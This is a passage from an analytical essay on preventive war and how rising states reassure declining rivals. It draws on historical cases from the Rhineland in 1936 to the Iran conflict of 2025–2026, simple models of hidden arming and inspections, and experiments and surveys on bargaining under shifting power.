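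In February 1936 the French foreign minister, Pierre-Etienne Flandin, asked the military how France might discourage a German move into the Rhineland. The war minister, General Louis Maurin, replied that if France occupied the zone, it would risk looking like the aggressor and having to face Germany alone. Hitler's speeches may have helped Germany most by making a French attack harder to justify to the British and to French voters, even if they did not convince French ministers. We cannot measure how much the speeches contributed, because both publics had plenty of other reasons to oppose a war.

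Britain had already told the French ambassador that the demilitarised zone was not a vital British interest. The day after German troops marched in, the British war secretary told the German ambassador that most British people probably did not care "two hoots" about it. *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (Ripsman and Levy, 2008) argues that British leaders expected an eventual war and were playing for time, rather than simply trusting Hitler, because they expected British rearmament to reverse Germany's advantage by the end of the decade.

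German leaders had good information about French reluctance. A German foreign ministry official learned from a confidant of the French prime minister, Pierre Laval, that the French general staff was neither ready nor willing to go to war immediately over the Rhineland. The German foreign minister repeatedly assured Hitler that France would not respond with force, but also advised sending few troops to avoid looking hostile. Fuerst concludes that the operation was much less of a gamble than many accounts suggest. The operation fits his prediction that a rising state will press a reluctant rival but stop short of provoking it.

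The model fits 1933 less well. Hitler then thought an attack was a real possibility. Under the model, a rising state in that position should either accept limits that its rival can believe or say nothing and risk an attack. Hitler instead offered assurances and kept arming. Fuerst treats Germany's part in the disarmament talks as a way to avoid provoking other powers too early and to find out whether they would fight. That is persuasive, but it makes false reassurance a separate policy, useful even when the rival government does not believe it. The promises were not binding, since no voter or parliament in Germany could punish Hitler for breaking them.

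The model also predicts that a coercive rise will not end in war once power has shifted, but Germany attacked France in 1940. Fuerst considers this a minor problem for the model because he set out to explain how states behave before the shift. It is a serious problem for a declining state, which has to forecast what happens afterwards. Britain in 1903 and France in 1936 both gave way to a rising state because they expected a war to do them too much harm. Britain was lucky that its rival did not later attack, but it would have had almost as much reason to give way to one that did.

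### West Germany and France, 1949–1955

Germany had invaded France three times in seventy years, and after 1945 French governments wanted to keep it weak. Britain and the United States wanted western Germany to recover so that it could help hold back the Soviet Union. After the Korean War began in 1950, the Americans wanted West Germany armed as well. France could not stop this on its own, but as an occupying power it could obstruct West Germany's recovery, and it could veto West German membership of NATO.

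Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's first chancellor, saw that French perceptions mattered more than his country's real intentions. He told a newspaper in 1949 that "what matters is whether France considers us harmless". In 1951 his government agreed to put coal and steel, the industries needed for any large war effort, under a joint European authority. It also accepted the break-up of the big Ruhr companies, though only after hard bargaining and American pressure.

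Rearmament took longer. France proposed in 1950 that German soldiers should serve in a European army, mixed with other nationalities in the smallest possible units, and that Germany should have no defence ministry or general staff. The resulting treaty of 1952 was less harsh on Germany but would still have merged much of the French army into the common force. The French parliament rejected it in August 1954.

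Within two months the governments had an alternative. Under the Paris agreements of October 1954, West Germany would join NATO with no more than twelve divisions and a general staff that could not act independently of the alliance. Adenauer renounced the production of atomic, biological and chemical weapons, guided missiles, strategic bombers and heavy warships. An agency of the Western European Union, a defence pact that included Britain and France, would monitor arms production. Britain promised to keep four divisions and a tactical air force on the continent for as long as its partners wished, and the Western allies kept the right to station troops in West Germany. The West German government also promised never to use force to reunify the country or change its borders.

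Hitler could have made that final promise, and in the 1930s he made several like it. The other terms, however, would constrain a German government whatever its intentions. A hostile chancellor in 1960 would have inherited an army without bombers or long-range missiles, a general staff tied to NATO, foreign inspectors, and allied divisions already in the country. He could have tried to rearm, but other governments would probably have noticed, and they had troops at hand. The Paris terms lowered the chance that he could rearm in time, which was what mattered in the earlier example of arms limits. They also partly addressed Copeland's worry about future governments, although the allies dropped a clause from 1952 that would have bound a reunified Germany to West Germany's treaties.

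Even the renunciation of weapons would have been weaker without the inspectors and the allied troops. Adenauer later claimed that John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, had told him at the conference that the pledge would hold only while circumstances stayed the same, and that he had agreed. Fuerst points out that neither the conference records nor the other participants confirm the story. If Adenauer did see the pledge as conditional, France needed the other safeguards all the more.

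French officials valued the whole arrangement. René Massigli, the ambassador in London, reportedly exclaimed that France had waited fifty years for the British commitment. The prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, told his embassies that the new union, the British guarantee and Germany's self-restraint together gave effective protection. Much of France's reassurance about Germany therefore came from other countries.

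The rejected 1952 treaty had also barred West Germany from making most of these weapons, which supports the same conclusion. Fuerst suggests that the same limits became sufficient in 1954 because Western rearmament had made a revived Germany look less threatening. That may be right, but the Paris agreements also left the French army under French control and put British divisions on the continent. Either change could have won French votes even if the fear of Germany had stayed the same.

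German restraint did not prevent a war in these years, because none was in prospect. Fuerst says France never seriously considered using force against a country already defeated and occupied. West Germany was trying to end French opposition to its rearmament, and France was under heavy pressure to give in anyway. Dulles had threatened an "agonising reappraisal" of America's commitment to Europe, and Winston Churchill, then prime minister, was prepared to build a new alliance without France if it used its veto. The Soviet threat also gave France a reason to want German soldiers. Reassurance probably affected the terms and timing of German rearmament more than whether it happened. Fuerst thinks it extremely unlikely that France would have dropped its opposition without German concessions, but he admits that nobody can tell how long it could have held out.

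When West Germany made these promises, it already had foreign troops on its soil and had no army to give up. In return, it received near-complete sovereignty and a place in NATO. A rising power that governs itself and has large forces would have to invite the inspectors and foreign troops in, and would have much more to lose.

### How much three cases can prove

Fuerst's remaining case ended in war. In the autumn of 1955 Egypt confirmed a large arms purchase from Czechoslovakia, and Israel feared an attack once the Egyptian army had learned to use the weapons. In January 1956 the Israeli prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, still argued publicly against a preventive war. Israel invaded the Sinai that autumn, after France and Britain secretly agreed to join in, which made the war much less risky for Israel. Fuerst concludes that Egypt did so little to calm Israeli fears because President Nasser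 underestimated the danger and believed that a settlement with Israel would wreck his standing at home and in the Arab world.

Each of the model's outcomes therefore has one case: reassurance in the 1950s, coercion in the 1930s, and preventive war in 1956. The best evidence from these cases is about how leaders reasoned. Adenauer made concessions because he expected France to obstruct him, and Hitler moved when he expected France to do nothing. Fuerst is right that theories that look only at the declining state's choice leave out these expectations.

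But his main result is that reassurance is a common and effective way to avert preventive action, and one example of each outcome cannot show which is common. In the only example of successful reassurance, the declining state was not considering war, so the case cannot show that arms limits would have stopped a government that was.

Some of the model's predictions also failed. The model implies that rising states will usually prefer promises to arms limits if the two are equally reliable. West Germany relied mainly on arms limits, and Fuerst suspects that France had little faith in German promises. This supports Yoder's argument that leaders have trouble binding themselves when they want to reassure a rival. The model also assumes that the rising state knows how willing its rival is to strike. Nasser did not know, and if such mistakes are common, rising states will often offer reassurance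 too late.

Fuerst's account offers two explanations for Egypt's silence, and either would make it consistent with the theory. If Nasser had expected an attack and still offered nothing, the political harm of reassuring Israel would explain his silence. If reassurance would have done him little political harm, his misjudgement of the threat would explain it. A stricter test would estimate both the political harm and the leader's perception of the threat before looking at what the rising state did. Fuerst thinks Nasser would probably have refused to reassure Israel even if he had taken the threat seriously. If so, a clearer Israeli warning would not have helped, and the war came because reassurance was too politically damaging for Nasser to offer.

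## Proving that a weapon programme is absent

Egypt confirmed its arms purchase in 1955, so Israel only had to guess what Nasser would do with the weapons. In other cases the threatened state does not know whether the weapons exist. If it fears that its rival is secretly building a nuclear bomb, the rival's promises about its intentions are of little help. The rival has to show that it has no bomb programme, which is much harder than showing that it has one.

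### How hidden arming leads to mistaken wars

Debs and Monteiro model this problem in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a decision to arm, which a rival's threats can influence. In the standard account of preventive war, power instead shifts on its own, as when one economy outgrows another.

In one model, a weaker state decides whether to pay for a weapons programme. The weapon takes time to build, but once finished it lets the state insist on better terms. Before then, the stronger state may or may not notice the programme, and it has to choose whether to attack.

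If the stronger state can see every programme, there is no war. The weaker state does not start a dangerous programme because it knows the stronger state would attack before the weapon was ready. If a weapon would do the stronger state less harm than a war, the stronger state lets its rival arm.

Secrecy changes this. The weaker state may now hope to present the finished weapon as an accomplished fact. The stronger state knows about that temptation, so the absence of evidence no longer reassures it. The reasoning can be reduced to a simple rule. Let q be the probability, in the stronger state's judgment, that its rival is secretly arming. Let L be what the stronger state would lose to an armed rival, and C what it would lose by fighting. It attacks without evidence if

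qL > C

War is possible when the weapon would harm the stronger state more than a war would, the weaker state wants the weapon enough to risk being attacked, and a weapon programme has a good chance of escaping notice.

Suppose L is 0.5 and C is 0.1, so the stronger state attacks if it puts q, the chance of a hidden programme, above 0.2. For the weaker state, the finished weapon adds 0.5 to its payoff, the programme subtracts 0.05 and an attack subtracts 0.4. If the stronger state attacked only on evidence, arming would be worthwhile whenever the chance of detection was below one half. Suppose the chance of detection is only 0.2. The weaker state will not always stay unarmed, because its rival would then never attack without evidence and arming would be worthwhile, and it will not always arm, because its rival would then always attack. In equilibrium it arms a little less than a quarter of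 the time, which keeps q at exactly 0.2 when no evidence is found. The stronger state sometimes attacks without evidence, and four in five of those attacks hit a state that has no programme.

If the cost of war falls to 0.05, the share of mistaken attacks rises to nine in ten, because the stronger state needs less suspicion to justify attacking. Debs and Monteiro also find in their full model that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to target states that are not arming. But once the chance of detection exceeds one half, the weaker state stops arming and its rival has no reason to attack. An unarmed state therefore seems to have a strong reason to let inspectors in.

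### Iraq

After the 1991 war over Kuwait, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. Inspectors uncovered and dismantled a nuclear programme much larger than foreign intelligence services had suspected. In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed much of its chemical and biological stock and kept few records, so it lost the best evidence that it had disarmed. It hid its biological weapons programme until 1995, and its relations with the inspectors stayed bad. They left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country.

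Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. A UN commission under Hans Blix carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites in less than four months. It found a few empty chemical warheads and a missile that exceeded the range limit, which Iraq began to destroy under supervision. On 7 March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Blix told the Security Council the same day that the remaining questions would take months to settle. The United States invaded less than two weeks later.

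A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a weapon programme is absent unless it would probably have found a real one. Suppose a government is 90 percent sure that its rival is hiding weapons and thinks inspectors would have an 80 percent chance of finding them. If they find nothing, its estimate should fall to 64 percent. If it thinks the rival is so practised at deception that inspectors would have only a 30 percent chance, its estimate should fall only to 86 percent. Both figures are far above the 20 percent that justified war in the example. Iraq's past concealment hurt it in this way, because American officials read gaps in its accounts as signs of hidden stocks.

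Saddam Hussein had reasons to leave doubt about Iraq's weapons. After his capture he told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react to his obstructing inspectors. Iraq had fought Iran for eight years in the 1980s, and Tehran would also have seen any proof he gave Washington. He did not expect a full invasion. He also suspected the inspectors of spying, with some justification, since American intelligence had used the earlier inspections to eavesdrop on his government. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer calls a further difficulty the "cheater's dilemma". Each honest disclosure also showed that Iraq had lied before, so telling the truth could bring more suspicion and punishment.

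After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons that year. The group found no sign of a biological weapons programme after 1996, and only small numbers of old chemical shells. It also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild some of these capabilities once sanctions ended, although it found no written plan. The American government had been wrong about Iraq's weapons but may have had better grounds for worrying about what Iraq would do later. Even perfect inspections in 2003 could not have removed that worry, though inspectors who stayed could have watched for attempts to rebuild.

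Debs and Monteiro use the invasion to illustrate their theory. It fits well in one respect, since a very strong state attacked a weak one on ambiguous evidence, expecting a short war. David Lake, a political scientist who tested bargaining theories against the same war, was less satisfied with explanations that treat both governments as rational, arguing that leaders on both sides held on to mistaken beliefs and that the Americans neglected the costs of occupation. The rule above uses the costs leaders expect, accurate or not, so it can allow for that second error, but it does not explain why American leaders learned so little from the inspections. Another difficulty is that removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998. If Washington wanted him gone with or without weapons, proving that he had none would not have made him safe.

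### The 2015 agreement with Iran

Iran's nuclear programme was easier to watch than Iraq's alleged one, because Iran admitted to enriching uranium and said it wanted the uranium for power stations. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations typically need up to 5 percent and bombs about 90 percent, and the same machines, called centrifuges, can produce both. In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment in an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union.

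| Subject | Limit or check | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | No higher than 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kilograms, down from about 10,000 | 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest type, at the Natanz plant only | 10 years |
| Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | No enrichment | 15 years |
| Centrifuge production | IAEA monitoring | 20 years |
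| Uranium mines and mills | IAEA monitoring | 25 years |

Iran also removed the core of a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium for bombs. American officials estimated that Iran would now need about a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, instead of two or three months. In the model's terms, the agreement lengthened the delay before an attempt to arm could succeed and made arming easier to detect in the meantime. Inspectors had continuous access to the enrichment plants. If they suspected work at an undeclared site, a dispute procedure required Iran to let them in within 24 days. A secret programme would have needed a hidden plant and its own supply of ore and centrifuges, and inspectors were watching for all three.

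The agreement punished cheating through "snapback", the automatic return of UN sanctions. A party that accused Iran of a serious breach could notify the Security Council. The old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Russia and China therefore could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning. Iran had no comparable remedy if another party broke the agreement. It could only stop observing the limits on its own programme, which would make it look guilty.

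Critics of the agreement objected that its main limits would expire within 10 to 15 years and that it did nothing about Iran's missiles or its armed allies abroad. Their first objection resembles Copeland's problem of the future, since good behaviour until 2030 would be weak evidence of what Iran might do afterwards. But the United States changed course first, when President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and began restoring American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. In doing so, he reversed his predecessor's commitment. The United States was the stronger state, and unlike Iran it had not invited inspectors or dismantled anything.

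Iran kept to the limits for another year and then began to exceed them in steps. From 2021 it enriched some uranium to 60 percent and cut back the inspectors' access. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) dates the IAEA's last estimate of this material, 440.9 kilograms, to 13 June 2025. That would be enough for about ten bombs by the agency's yardstick, if enriched further. CBS News, as summarised in Iran Herald's *Chance for Peace*, reported that American intelligence agencies thought Iran had sought to be at the threshold of having a weapon rather than to have one, but Israeli intelligence disagreed.

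Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent shortened the time available to detect a move to a bomb, because a state that needs only weeks to finish enriching may be able to do so between inspections. Stopping at the threshold may still have looked safe to Iran, since it offered some of the leverage of a bomb without the provocation of building one.

### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

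On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, which prevented the visit. American and Iranian negotiators had been due to meet two days later. The United States joined the attack on 22 June, and a ceasefire took effect on 24 June.

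The inequality may explain why the attack came then and not earlier. In 2024 Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had armed partly to deter such a strike, and had damaged Iran's air defences. Israel could therefore expect smaller losses from an attack, just as Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent was growing. This explanation is plausible but too easy to construct afterwards, since almost any date would coincide with some change in expected losses or perceived danger.

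The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that the agency knew were working. In response, Iran shut inspectors out of those sites, so the outside world lost track of the uranium. Seventeen months later, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. The agency's chief had said in March that much of the most highly enriched uranium was probably in tunnels at Isfahan. Although the strikes set back what Iran could produce at its known plants, they left foreign governments much less certain about what it might be doing elsewhere.

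UN sanctions returned in September 2025 after Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback. American and Iranian officials resumed talks in February 2026, while the United States assembled its largest force in the region since the invasion of Iraq. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again. Their opening strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other officials. The American government gave several reasons for the war, including Iran's nuclear programme, regime change and the killing of Iranian protesters. Prevention was therefore only part of its case, and Iran's rulers could not satisfy the aim of regime change by disarming.

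In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that it required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions but not permanently end them. Analysts quoted in Hussain's *2 wars later, US-Iran nuclear diplomacy returns to square one* (2026) saw a return to the old exchange of nuclear limits for sanctions relief. The exchange was uneven, because a president can end a waiver much faster than Iran can enrich diluted uranium again. On 24 June, Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the IAEA's chief expected inspections to resume. Two weeks later the ceasefire collapsed after attacks in the Strait of Hormuz.

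By early December 2026 the two sides were still exchanging occasional strikes, and the American navy was blockading Iran's ports. On 1 December Trump said, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer," according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026). Three days later a top Iranian security official, the country's most senior, called Iran's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Trump had meanwhile said that it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government. Inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. Their only inspections in the previous quarter were at Bushehr, an undamaged power station, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

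### The state that disarms needs assurance too

Western governments accuse Iran of stonewalling. Iran has cited security concerns and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information as reasons for refusing access, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Iran may also be hiding something, and would give the same reasons if it were. But a government with nothing to hide would also have cause to worry, because inspectors who locate uranium to account for it also identify targets for bombing. In early November, ABC News' *Tehran's 'finger on the trigger,' Ghalibaf says amid negotiations* (2026) reported that Trump was hinting at strikes on Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz. Checks on AI development could likewise expose the sites they inspect to attack.

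A threat to attack a state for arming works only if the state expects to be left alone when it stays unarmed. Thomas Schelling, a founder of deterrence theory, pointed out that every deterrent threat includes a promise, often unspoken, not to attack if the other side complies. In the example with a hidden programme, suppose inspections raise the chance of detection to 0.6. Arming then has an expected value of −0.09 to the weaker state, while staying unarmed is worth 0 if nobody attacks it, so it stays unarmed. But suppose it thinks its rival may attack later anyway unless it has a finished weapon by then. Since an attack would cost it 0.4, arming becomes the better choice once it puts the chance of such an attack above about 0.23. The inspections are then no longer enough to keep the peace, although they detect cheating just as well as before.

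Iran has had good reason to think that chance is high. It kept to an agreement that the United States then abandoned, and it was twice attacked while negotiating. In November 2026 the United States launched new strikes on Iran while Trump was claiming progress in talks (Euronews, *US launches new strikes on Iran as Trump claims progress in talks*, 2026). The American and Israeli governments can answer that Iran used earlier talks to gain time, and that by 2026 it had kept inspectors away from the bombed sites for eight months. Each side's fear is reasonable given what the other has done, which makes it hard for either to go first.

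Libya is a simpler case. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed, after secret talks with the United States and Britain, to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and his longer-range missiles. American and British teams removed the nuclear equipment within months. This was far better evidence than a declaration, and both governments accepted it. They eased Libya's isolation, and in 2006 the United States restored full diplomatic relations. In 2011, when Gaddafi's forces threatened to crush an uprising, NATO countries bombed them under a UN mandate to protect civilians, and rebels killed Gaddafi that October.

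North Korea's foreign ministry went too far when it said during the 2011 bombing that disarmament had been a trick to make Libya easier to invade, and so did Khamenei when he drew a similar lesson in public. There is no evidence that the governments that accepted Libya's disarmament in 2003 were planning to attack it later, and the programme had been so far from producing a bomb that Gaddafi might not have had one by 2011 even if he had kept it. But their good faith in 2003 did not protect him when other leaders decided to attack eight years later for other reasons. This is Copeland's problem of the future, but here the weaker state has to worry about it.

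West Germany's 1954 arms limits came with NATO membership, so the troops that could enforce them also protected the country. Neither Libya nor Iran received anything similar. A disarming state can keep some ability to rebuild its programme as insurance, but that ability makes its rival suspicious. It can also disarm in small steps, giving up part of its stock each time it receives something that the other side would find hard to take back. The draft that Iran Herald described in June 2026 staggered payments to Iran according to its compliance. This protects the United States against Iranian cheating, but money alone does not protect Iran from attack.

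### Why the attackers' strength matters

The United States and Israel were far stronger than the countries they attacked, and neither expected Iraq or Iran to overtake it. They were declining only in the sense that a nuclear weapon would have reduced their advantage over one opponent. American leaders mainly stood to lose the freedom to use or threaten force in the region, while Israeli leaders also feared for their country's survival.

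In a contest between great powers, C is usually much larger, and once it exceeds L, the quality of inspections has little effect on the danger of preventive war. A great power that limits one kind of weapon normally keeps enough other forces to inflict heavy losses on an attacker. It therefore depends less on its rival's promise than Libya did, but has much less reason to accept inspections as intrusive as those the Security Council imposed on a defeated Iraq.

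Even a stronger attacker can underestimate the expense and disruption of a war. By November 2026 the Pentagon put its own spending on the Iran war at $48.3 billion, and Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz had caused the largest disruption of oil supplies on record. A state that attacks on suspicion because it expects a cheap war may therefore find the war too expensive, even if the suspicion is correct.

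## What experiments and counts of past declines show

In a laboratory, researchers can change one condition, keep the rest fixed and see whether people fight more often. They can't do that with history, for example by rerunning Britain's decline with a less friendly United States, or the talks with Iran with a more believable American promise. But the players in these experiments are mostly students, with only a few dollars at stake. Statistical counts cover real declines, but they can't hold other conditions fixed the way an experiment can.

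### Bargaining games with shifting power

In most games about trust, players cooperate more if they expect to meet again many times. Fearon's model of preventive war implies the reverse.

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) tested this with two groups of 36 students. One player offered the other a share of a prize worth 1. Rejecting the offer meant war, which cost each player 0.2, and the winner kept the whole prize in that round and every later one. The player making the offers had a 30 percent chance of winning a war in the first round and a 70 percent chance after that. After each round, the game had a 30 percent chance of continuing for one group and a 70 percent chance for the other. Fearon's condition for preventive war held only for the group whose games were more likely to continue, so the model predicted that this group would reject every first offer and the other would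 reject none. Each student played every other member of a session once, and then the whole series was repeated.

| First offers rejected | 30% chance of continuing | 70% chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first series | 55% | 54% |
| All offers, second series | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of 0.7 or more, first series | 24% | 43% |
| Offers of 0.7 or more, second series | 35% | 61% |

The difference between players with a short future and those with a long one is small and statistically weak across all offers, even in the second series. It is much clearer for generous offers, which the model expects players with a short future to accept. Players with a long future turned down most of even these offers, although accepting would have given them at least 70 percent of the first prize. The model was still far from right about how often people fight. It predicted that players with a short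 future would reject no offers, but they rejected half, partly because offers in the second series averaged only 0.63, below the model's acceptable minimum of 0.73.

Power shifted in both of Tingley's groups, so the comparison shows the effect of a longer future, not the effect of the shift itself. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, isolated the commitment problem and found that it made conflict much more common. Adding private information made no significant difference once power was shifting. These results support Fearon's claim that two sides who know everything about each other can still fail to make a deal.

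### When the rising player can give up its advantage

The experiment closest to the question of restraint is in Quek's doctoral thesis, *Rationalist Causes of War* (2013). Two players bargained over 10 points. The rising player proposed a division, and the declining player could accept it or fight at once. If the declining player accepted, the rising player could revise its demand after growing stronger. An early war took 2 points from each side and left each with 3. A later war left the rising player with 5 and the declining player with 1, so the rising player could demand 9 points and expect to get them. However, before the declining player made its first choice, the rising player could cancel its future growth by cutting its military investment. A later war would then also leave each side with 3.

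Sixty-four people played three rounds, making 96 pairings. The rising player chose to make the cut in 51 percent of them, and the share rose from 41 percent in the first round to 56 percent in the third. War broke out in 20 percent of the pairings with a cut and 77 percent of those without one.

Quek takes the 51 percent as a sign that such restraint is not rare, but it is surprisingly low given the payoffs in the model. A rising player that kept its advantage should have expected an immediate war and 3 points, while one that gave it up could hope for as many as 7. The sacrifice looks less clearly worthwhile at the war rates actually observed. A rising player that kept its advantage would have averaged about 4.5 points even if it took 9 whenever peace held. One that gave up its advantage and then split the prize evenly would have averaged 4.6, so it had to bargain for more than half to do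 clearly better. A rising state's leaders might therefore not be foolish to keep their advantage if they thought their rival would probably give way.

The players chose whether to make the cut, so part of the gap between 20 and 77 percent may reflect differences between those who did and those who did not. Quek adjusted for the size of their first offers and their attitudes to risk, and the relationship held. He also compared the results with an earlier game in which nobody could make a cut. In that game 75 percent of pairs fought, close to the 77 percent when the rising player could have made the cut but declined. Refusing to disarm therefore does not seem to have alarmed the other side more than never having had the option, which is mildly encouraging for a rising state that cannot restrain itself in this way.

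The cut worked under ideal conditions. The declining player saw it with certainty, it removed the whole shift in power, and the rising player could not undo it. Iraq had no equally certain way to prove that it had disarmed. The experiment shows what a believable limit on power can do, but not how a government could make one believable.

In another of Quek's games, a war would have given a strategic advantage to a third player that threatened the two bargainers. War became much less common, though the third player had no wish to keep the peace. This resembles the argument drawn from Shifrinson that a common enemy can make peace between two rivals more secure. But when the third player was the rival of only one bargainer, the rising player used its position to make smaller final offers. A third power may therefore prevent a war without protecting the declining state from a bad bargain.

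### Whether players can read good intentions

Quek's cut made the rising player's character irrelevant. Yoder and Haynes tested the harder case, in which benign players have to recognise one another. Their 321 participants, almost all undergraduates, played Kydd's game, in which power does not shift. Each participant knew the chance that their partner was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The stakes in the first round ranged from a fifth to twice those in the second.

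The results were in the direction Kydd's mechanism predicts. At the lowest first-round stakes, benign players made just under 60 percent of the cooperative moves, so cooperation revealed little about whether a player was benign. At the highest stakes they made nearly 85 percent, but few players cooperated. Benign pairs therefore did best at intermediate stakes. Participants also updated their beliefs more after a riskier gesture.

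Benign pairs still cooperated far less than the model predicted. At the best stakes, they cooperated in the second round just over 40 percent of the time, averaged over all levels of trust. The rate peaked at 54 percent with the highest trust, where the model predicts 100 percent. With the lowest trust, 60 to 80 percent of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at middling stakes. These results are hard to reconcile with Kydd's conclusion that benign states can identify each other however mistrustful they are at the start.

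Excessive suspicion was part of the reason. In one high-trust version, cooperating at first was worth an average of 91 cents given how others behaved, compared with 65 cents for defecting. More generally, benign players who defected when they should have cooperated raised their trust less after seeing a partner cooperate than those who cooperated did. They also guessed their partner's type correctly only 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who cooperated. Yoder and Haynes conclude that some people are disposed to assume the worst, and that anarchy does not force everyone to do so. Whether restraint reassures a declining state may therefore depend heavily on who governs it.

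In Quek's experiments on threats, senders of signals behaved as the theory expects but receivers did not. A player could give up 2 points when making a threat, but a bluffer had too little to gain from being believed to make this worthwhile. Players who meant their threats were much more likely to give up the points, but receivers who saw them do so did not back down significantly more often. In a survey, Quek also varied how much a country spent on mobilising its army, and this had no significant effect on how credible people found its threat. People found a threat more credible when its maker had announced it publicly and would face serious political consequences at home for abandoning it.

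These results concern threats, so they are only indirect evidence about promises of restraint. They fit Fuerst's argument that a costly gesture does little unless it changes what a state can do or wants to do later. Yoder and Haynes's participants did respond to costlier cooperation, perhaps because the cost came from trusting the other player, who had an obvious reason to notice that trust.

### Surveys about assurances

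Surveys can ask about a real country instead of an abstract game. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, asked a nationally representative sample of Americans about an imaginary dispute in which China makes demands of the United States. They varied China's relative power and its record of restraint towards countries that had complied with its past demands. Respondents were more willing to comply when they believed both that China would punish defiance and that it would leave the United States alone if it complied. Greater Chinese power made the threats more credible but the assurances less credible. A record of restraint made the assurances more credible.

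The result for power is direct evidence of one of the barriers to reassurance that Yoder described, and the result for restraint suggests a remedy. But the survey measured only whether people trusted a state with a good record, and that trust may be misplaced if the state was still too weak to misbehave. Cebul and his colleagues recommend that states that are already powerful build a reputation for restraint, and such a state's record is better evidence of its intentions.

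Public opinion in the promising state matters as well. Yoder doubted that voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a country they disliked. Jack Levy and several co-authors (2015) found evidence, cited by Cebul and colleagues, that leaders do lose political support at home when they promise to stay out of a conflict and then enter it, which gives promises of restraint some credibility. The public can monitor a promise to stay out of a war more easily than a promise not to squeeze a weaker rival, because a state can squeeze a rival through many small demands.

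A signal that would persuade a neutral observer may not persuade the people who most need persuading. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun 2020) reports two survey experiments with members of the American public on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals most changed the minds of those who had needed the least reassurance, so opinions moved further apart. In a formal model, everyone who sees the same signal moves in the same direction, but in practice a rising state's sacrifice may strengthen the doves in a rival state without changing the hawks' minds. If the hawks are in office, the sacrifice may achieve very little until they leave.

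### Counting declines

In *Graceful Decline?*, Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent (2011) identified all eighteen cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking by economic output and stayed down for at least five years. The declining power retrenched in eleven to fifteen of these cases (61 to 83 percent), depending on how one classifies the ambiguous ones. Retrenching meant cutting forces or commitments, or otherwise pursuing less ambitious policies. Six of the fifteen possible retrenchers later regained their old rank, while none of the three states that clearly failed to retrench did.

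Even the remaining cases were not all preventive wars, because a state can refuse to cut back without attacking anyone. Quek's thesis includes a count that starts from wars rather than declines, covering all international wars fought in East Asia between 1900 and 2000. This count can show how often fear of future weakness preceded war, but it cannot show how often no war followed that fear.

Even so, the eighteen cases are an imperfect sample for studying preventive war. The count includes a state only after its economy has fallen in rank. A government that attacks because it foresees decline might attack before its economy falls, and victory might prevent the fall altogether. Copeland's theory also holds that the dangerous state is one with a military lead and poor long-term prospects, and a ranking by current output measures neither.

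The count also records what declining states did, but not what rising states did to reassure them. Adding that information would be of limited help, because rising states have most reason to offer reassurance when they fear an attack. Suppose that twenty of fifty dangerous declines would end in war without reassurance, and that reassurance reduces the number to ten. In fifty safe declines, nobody offers reassurance and one ends in war. A researcher comparing the two groups would find ten wars with reassurance and one without, and might conclude that reassurance was harmful when it had halved the number of wars in the dangerous declines.

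### Measuring what leaders expected

A second kind of count uses pairs of states to test whether larger power shifts make conflict more likely. But preventive war depends on the shift that leaders expected, and the data record only the shift that happened. If an attack stops a rival's growth, the data will not show the growth that the attacker feared. Douglas Lemke, who has studied the problem statistically, is among those who point to severe measurement difficulties, and Tingley notes that scholars still dispute how much preventive motives explain.

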